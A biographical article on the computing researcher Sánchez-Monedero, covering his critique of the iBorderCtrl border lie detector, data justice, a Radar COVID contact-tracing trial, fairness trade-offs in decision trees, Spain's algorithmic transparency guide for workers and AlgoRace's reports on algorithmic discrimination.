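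In *The politics of deceptive borders*, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) examined the lie detector using its developers' publications. The developers had recorded 32 people playing truthful or deceptive travellers. Some of the deceptive ones packed soap powder as pretend drugs and gave false answers about their luggage. The software represented each second of video with 38 features, such as blinks of the left eye and reddening of the face, and a neural network learned to label the answers true or false.

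The system works only if lying produces an emotion, the emotion shows on the face in much the same way in everyone, and lying at the border is a sign of guilt. Reviews of earlier research had found that people who judge honesty from behaviour do little better than chance, partly because honest people also work hard to seem honest. The measurements were also doubtful, because iBorderCtrl filmed at 30 frames per second, while researchers usually film micro-expressions at about 200. The shortest micro-expressions can last as little as a twenty-fifth of a second, so they would fill about one frame.

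The reported accuracy, averaged over nine tests, was 75.6% for truthful people and 73.7% for deceptive ones. One passage in the article swaps these figures, but its table and calculations give them correctly. Each test used one truthful and one deceptive person whose data had not been used to train the network. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 100% on the truthful person and from 10% to 100% on the deceptive one, so the averages are of little use in predicting how the system would judge a new traveller.

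When the same people appeared in both training and testing, accuracy rose to about 95%. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik suspected that the network was overfitting, which means learning details of its training data that do not carry over to new people. The dataset had 86,586 examples, but many came from the same few faces. In his 2018 working paper on borders, Sánchez-Monedero had objected that the main results came from using the same people in training and testing. The later article separates the two experiments, and the objection applies only to the 95% figure.

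The authors then asked what would happen if the reported accuracy were real. In a later presentation for AlgoRace, a Spanish group that studies and campaigns on AI and racial discrimination, Sánchez-Monedero used the example of 1,000 travellers, 10 of whom are lying:

- The system catches 73.7% of the 10 liars, or about 7.
- It wrongly flags 24.45% of the 990 honest travellers, or about 242.
- It therefore flags about 249 people, of whom 7 are lying. That is under 3%.

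The result depends heavily on how common lying is, and the project's public documents did not include an estimate of this. If 5% of travellers lie, 13.7% of those flagged are liars. That share reaches half only if about one traveller in four lies.

The developers suggested that a larger and more varied set of training data might let the system work across different kinds of travellers. The project also presented it as an aid to border guards, who would question anyone it flagged, so a flag would not mean automatic refusal. This weakens the base-rate argument somewhat. If the accuracy figures held, guards in the example could question a quarter of the travellers and find about three-quarters of the liars. But 242 honest people would still face suspicion because of their faces. The experiment on 32 people also gives little reason to trust the figures, which is a stronger objection than the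 base rate.

*Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024), a study of human rights risks, cites the article in its account of iBorderCtrl. It reports that the EU had funded several such projects but that no lie or emotion detectors were in use at its borders.

### Beyond privacy and fairness

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik had asked what purpose a project like iBorderCtrl serves, apart from whether it works. They developed that question in *Data justice* (Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, 2022), an essay for the *Internet Policy Review* that came out after Sánchez-Monedero had returned to Córdoba. In it, they used the term "data justice" for approaches that judge data systems by their effects on social justice and power.

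They began with the public debate about privacy that followed Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed mass surveillance by intelligence agencies. Much of that debate set security against individual privacy, and they thought this left out how organisations use data to sort whole populations. Information about other people can shape how a system classifies someone, even if that person has guarded their own data carefully. The harm also falls mostly on poor and marginalised groups, so it is misleading to speak as if surveillance affected everyone alike.

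Their second criticism was of fairness as computer scientists usually define it, as a statistical property of a model. The COMPAS dispute had shown that there is no agreed definition, so technologists have to choose one, and the authors believed that technologists had no special right to make that choice. Measuring a system's fairness also leaves its task unquestioned. Developers could equalise a border lie detector's error rates across ethnic groups, for example, without giving any reason to screen travellers' faces for lies.

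Dencik and Sánchez-Monedero wanted the people affected by a system to help define the problem, and accepted that the answer might have nothing to do with data or might be to abandon the system. They cited the Netherlands, where welfare and digital rights groups had together successfully challenged SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud.

The essay describes a debate more than it sets out a method. It does not explain how to settle disagreements between affected groups, or how to judge when a flawed system is worth repairing. It acknowledges disputes over what data justice covers, whom it protects and who should enforce it, and describes the term's meaning as "still up for grabs".

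## Return to the University of Córdoba and public work

Sánchez-Monedero returned to Córdoba in about 2021. A paper he co-wrote in January 2021 still gives his Cardiff affiliation, but the Universidad de Córdoba's *Memoria de Actividades Curso 2021/2022* lists him as a distinguished researcher in its computing department. The 2022/2023 edition lists him under a Beatriz Galindo contract, a fixed-term university post backed by the Spanish government and meant to attract researchers with experience abroad. According to his author page at the *Internet Policy Review*, he worked in AYRNA again and remained an affiliate of the Data Justice Lab.

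According to the University of Córdoba, he taught computing to students of civil engineering and of energy and mineral resources. A 2023 presentation for AlgoRace also mentions a teaching project on gender discrimination by algorithms for the university's AI courses.

He still held the Beatriz Galindo post on 20 March 2024, when he gave a talk on AI and work, *Inteligencia artificial al servicio de tus jefes* (Sánchez Monedero, 2024). A GitHub profile lists him as a research fellow at Córdoba but is undated, and Cardiff's staff page still shows the job he left, so neither is good evidence of where he works now.

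### Simulated infections on La Gomera

The January 2021 paper concerned digital contact tracing, in which phones identify people who have been near an infected person. Several governments had released apps for this during the COVID-19 pandemic with little evidence that they worked. In *A population-based controlled experiment assessing the epidemiological impact of digital contact tracing*, Rodríguez, Graña and colleagues (2021) tested Spain's app, Radar COVID, in San Sebastián de la Gomera, a town of about 10,000 people in the Canary Islands. Sánchez-Monedero was the thirteenth of fifteen authors, who included staff of the government department that had developed the app.

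Each phone with the app broadcasts random, short-lived identifiers over Bluetooth. If two phones stay within about two metres of each other for 15 minutes, both record a match. Anyone who tests positive receives a 12-digit code. If they choose to enter it, the app alerts the matching phones. Users give no name and do not log in.

The experiment ran from 29 June to 22 July 2020. In four mock outbreaks, the researchers gave codes to 349 people as if they had tested positive, then tracked what happened.

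| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the population using the app | about 33% |
| People given a code who entered it | 64% |
| Contacts alerted per code entered | 6.3 |
| Contacts who were strangers to the "infected" person | 23% to 39% |
| Alerted contacts who called the health line | 10% |

Human tracers in Spain were finding a median of about three contacts per case at the time, and they cannot find strangers the patient cannot name. The figure of 6.3 comes from the period after 15 July, when the researchers had recalibrated the Bluetooth settings. Before that, it was about 1.5.

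The weak point was the last step, calling after an alert. Of 100 infected people with the app, 64 would enter their code. That would alert about 403 contacts, of whom about 40 would call. If only a third of infected people had the app, there would be about 13 calls for every 100 infections. Rodríguez and colleagues pointed out that some people might isolate after an alert without calling. People who knew that the outbreak was simulated also had less reason to call. Because the experiment involved no real transmission, it could not show whether the app would slow an epidemic.

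The app's privacy protections also made it harder to evaluate. People downloaded it more than 61,000 times during the experiment, but the researchers could not tell where. They estimated local use from downloads their promoters had helped with, downloads by the Canary Islands government and several assumptions. They could count each day's alerts but could not trace them to a particular case, so they could calculate the average number of contacts but not how much it varied.

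Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that digital tracing could be useful. According to *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a later systematic review, most countries gave up such tools after the first 18 months of the pandemic because too few people used them.

### The price of fairness in a decision tree

Later in 2021, Sánchez-Monedero returned to technical work on fairness with *How fair can we go in machine learning?*, a paper on decision trees. He wrote it with Ana Valdivia and Jorge Casillas, and it appeared in the *International Journal of Intelligent Systems*.

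A decision tree classifies people through a series of questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount. A reader can follow each decision from the first question to the result. The three authors searched many possible trees and compared their accuracy and fairness, to see how much of one a designer must give up to get more of the other.

There are several ways to measure fairness. Statistical parity compares how often two groups, a and b, receive the favourable answer:

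P(favourable answer | group a) − P(favourable answer | group b)

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people whose correct answer was favourable. On both measures, zero means that there is no gap. Suppose a search produces these four trees:

| Tree | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 20 points |
| B | 84% | 8 points |
| C | 82% | 10 points |
| D | 78% | 2 points |

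There is no reason to choose C, because B is both more accurate and fairer. A, B and D form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, on which any gain in fairness lowers accuracy. Going from A to B lowers accuracy by two points and narrows the gap by twelve. Going from B to D lowers accuracy by six points and narrows the gap by only six more.

In 2011 Sánchez-Monedero had combined accuracy and minimum sensitivity into a single score, partly because searching for a set of compromises took so long. A single score requires the designer to decide in advance how much each goal matters, while a curve lets people see the options before deciding.

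The curve still depends on the measure of fairness and on the data, and a search may miss better trees. The curve also can't show whether the recorded outcomes were fair, which had been his objection to predicting crime from arrests. Other researchers have since tried a simpler approach in *Talking Trees* (2025), asking a language model to build the tree and to make it fair. They tested this on Adult, a standard dataset with a known gender bias, using both measures above.

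### The Labour Ministry's guide

Spain's "Rider Law" of 2021 recognised delivery riders for online platforms as employees and required employers to disclose how they use algorithms. In 2022 the Labour Ministry published a guide to these duties and the related data protection rules. A committee of five experts, including Sánchez-Monedero and its coordinator, Gemma Galdon Clavell, prepared the guide. The text is credited to the committee as a whole, so his own share of it is not known.

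In *Algorithmic information in the workplace*, Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues (2022) distinguish two rights to information.

| | Individual workers and applicants | Workers' legal representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The GDPR | Article 64.4.d of Spain's Workers' Statute |
| Decisions covered | Those made without significant human intervention | Any that an algorithm affects, even if a person decides |
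| When the employer must inform them | Before it processes the data | Before it uses the algorithm, and before any change to it |

The 2019 hiring paper had left open how much a manager must do before a decision stops being automated. The committee answered that the person must have the competence and authority to decide and must consider all the available information. If software picks the ten best candidates and a manager interviews them, the rejection of everyone else is still an automated decision.

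The Workers' Statute requires employers to disclose an algorithm's "parameters, rules and instructions". The committee acknowledged that there is no technical consensus on what these words mean, and explained them using a simplified example of a delivery platform. The platform excludes riders who are more than a kilometre from the restaurant. It scores the rest on two variables, how close they are and how often they have recently been available at busy times, and gives each a weight of 50%. A rider who scores 9 out of 10 for distance and 4 for availability gets a total of 6.5. A rider who scores 6 for distance and 8 for availability gets 7, and so receives the first offer. The company would have to disclose the two variables, their weights and the one-kilometre rule.

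It would also have to name the software and its supplier, describe the training data and explain the possible consequences for workers, all in terms that people without technical knowledge can understand, but it would not have to hand over the source code. The questionnaire at the end of the guide includes a request for error rates, with separate figures for each profile that the algorithm assigns to people.

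The delivery example is easy because each variable has one fixed weight. In a neural network, a variable's influence can change from one person to the next, so a list of weights may explain little. The guide warns about such "black box" models and requires employers to say whether they use one, but it doesn't explain how to describe their logic accurately.

The rights it describes are also mostly rights to information. Employers must assess the impact of these systems on people's rights and change any design that turns out to discriminate. But they generally don't have to commission an algorithmic audit, or to negotiate over the algorithm except in cases such as collective dismissals. Galdon Clavell and colleagues pointed to collective bargaining as a way to go further. In December 2021 the delivery company Just Eat had agreed with two unions to put its algorithms under human supervision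 and not to use data such as sex or nationality that could lead to discrimination.

In his March 2024 talk, Sánchez Monedero said there had been little news of anyone using the guide. He also said the realities it faced included the priorities of workers and unions and the limited regulations.

### AlgoRace

Sánchez-Monedero was also a member of AlgoRace. La Marea's *AlgoRace, una herramienta contra el uso racista de la Inteligencia Artificial* names him in the launch team with the journalist Youssef M. Ouled, Valdivia and Paula Guerra Cáceres, a former president of SOS Racismo Madrid. The group wanted to bring people who experience racism into debates about AI and to make recommendations to public institutions.

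Its report, *Una introducción a la IA y la discriminación algorítmica para movimientos sociales* (Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero, 2022), came out in November 2022, with Valdivia and Sánchez-Monedero as principal investigators. They wrote it for anti-racist and human rights groups. Its central argument is that a system can discriminate even if it is equally accurate for everyone. For example, a fingerprint reader may work equally well on different groups, but the EU uses fingerprint databases to restrict the movement of migrants and not of its own citizens.

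Some of their cases show how technical choices affect the result. Spanish police used VeriPol to estimate whether a complaint was false. A single officer had labelled the training examples as true or false, so the program learned to reproduce that officer's judgment. Its developers reported that it correctly classified 83.54% of false complaints, but Valdivia and Sánchez-Monedero pointed out that this figure measures agreement with one officer. Nobody had published data on how well it detected complaints that were actually false.

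Another case was VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for estimating the risk of further violence against women who have reported abuse. An outside audit by the Eticas Foundation counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 after reporting violence and receiving no police protection. The report presents them as cases in which VioGén underestimated the risk, but it dates the system's introduction to 2007, so some of the deaths may predate it. The auditors had no access to the code or data because the ministry did not cooperate.

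Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero also pointed to harms that no test of a model would reveal, such as low pay for the people who label training data, the mining of lithium and cobalt, and the water that data centres use. They wanted audits to cover a system's environmental impact over its whole life. They noted that Spain had no public register of the algorithms its administration used, and that most of these systems had no published independent evaluation.

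Most of their recommendations are for social movements rather than governments. They encouraged groups to put AI on their agendas, request information, go to court and organise through unions. One of their examples of success seems overstated. They wrote that the union CCOO had used the Rider Law to make a delivery company reveal its algorithm, but in the headline of the article they cited, CCOO was only demanding this from Glovo. They also described the US four-fifths rule as four African Americans for every five white people, although the rule compares selection rates, not numbers of people.

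The report is a good introduction to how discrimination can enter an automated system. It is weaker as evidence of how often this happens, because the authors chose cases to illustrate the problem. These cases cannot establish their claim that AI is "in most cases" applied by the powerful to the less powerful.

### Whether to build it at all

In two talks, Sánchez-Monedero turned these arguments into questions for a general audience. The first, in April 2023, was *Aterrizando el debate sobre ética e inteligencia artificial* (Sánchez Monedero, 2023), or "Bringing the debate on ethics and artificial intelligence down to earth". He asked whether a system works, what "working" means and for whom, and whether a system that doesn't do what its makers promise serves some other purpose. In the second, in 2024, he also asked whether anyone should build the system, what it optimises and whether the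 people in charge would consider not using it. He called these the top ignored questions.

He thought technical debates often distract from them. People discuss black-box models, for instance, even though the institutions that use the models are just as opaque. He also thought ethics guidelines relied on abstract principles and included too little about how to apply them.

In 2023 he proposed running pilots, as in medicine, instead of following the "move fast and break things" approach. He also criticised medical AI, saying that only 41 of more than 50,000 articles on the subject had used a randomised control group.

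A defender of automated decisions could reply that without the software, a recruiter still has to choose among the applicants and a judge still has to decide whom to hold before trial. They may be as biased as the software, and their errors are often harder to measure. Sánchez-Monedero accepted part of this in 2024, when he said that automated hiring also offered opportunities to reduce discrimination. His idea of a pilot is probably the best way to settle such a dispute, provided that it compares the system with the people who now make the decision, though it would not settle whether the decision itself is legitimate.

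In both talks, he also criticised treating AI as a person. He defined AI as a set of techniques for automating cognitive tasks, which he distinguished from automating cognition itself. He argued that talking about a program as if it had intentions or moral judgment makes it less clear who is responsible when it fails. He also objected to mixing science fiction into the debate about automated decisions. His examples of misplaced questions included whether an AI has feelings and whether robots should pay taxes.

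The point about responsibility is strong, since an employer that rejects a candidate should answer for the decision whatever software it used. The AlgoRace report went further and predicted that AI would not become the technology of science fiction, with autonomy, consciousness and intentions. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero supported this with little more than a description of the systems they had studied, most of which they considered versions of classic algorithms. AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the prediction about autonomy now looks wrong, whatever one thinks about consciousness. A system also doesn't need feelings or intentions to do serious harm. A badly chosen goal and enough freedom to pursue it may be sufficient, and Sánchez Monedero's own question about what a system optimises applies here too.

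In a 2024 talk, he quoted the writer Cory Doctorow, who had argued that AI would not do people's jobs, but that their bosses might believe the claims made about it and replace them anyway. How far that holds depends on what the software can do, which has changed a great deal since. He ended by asking whether unions should only defend workers against new systems or also build their own tools, such as WorkIt, an app for union organising.
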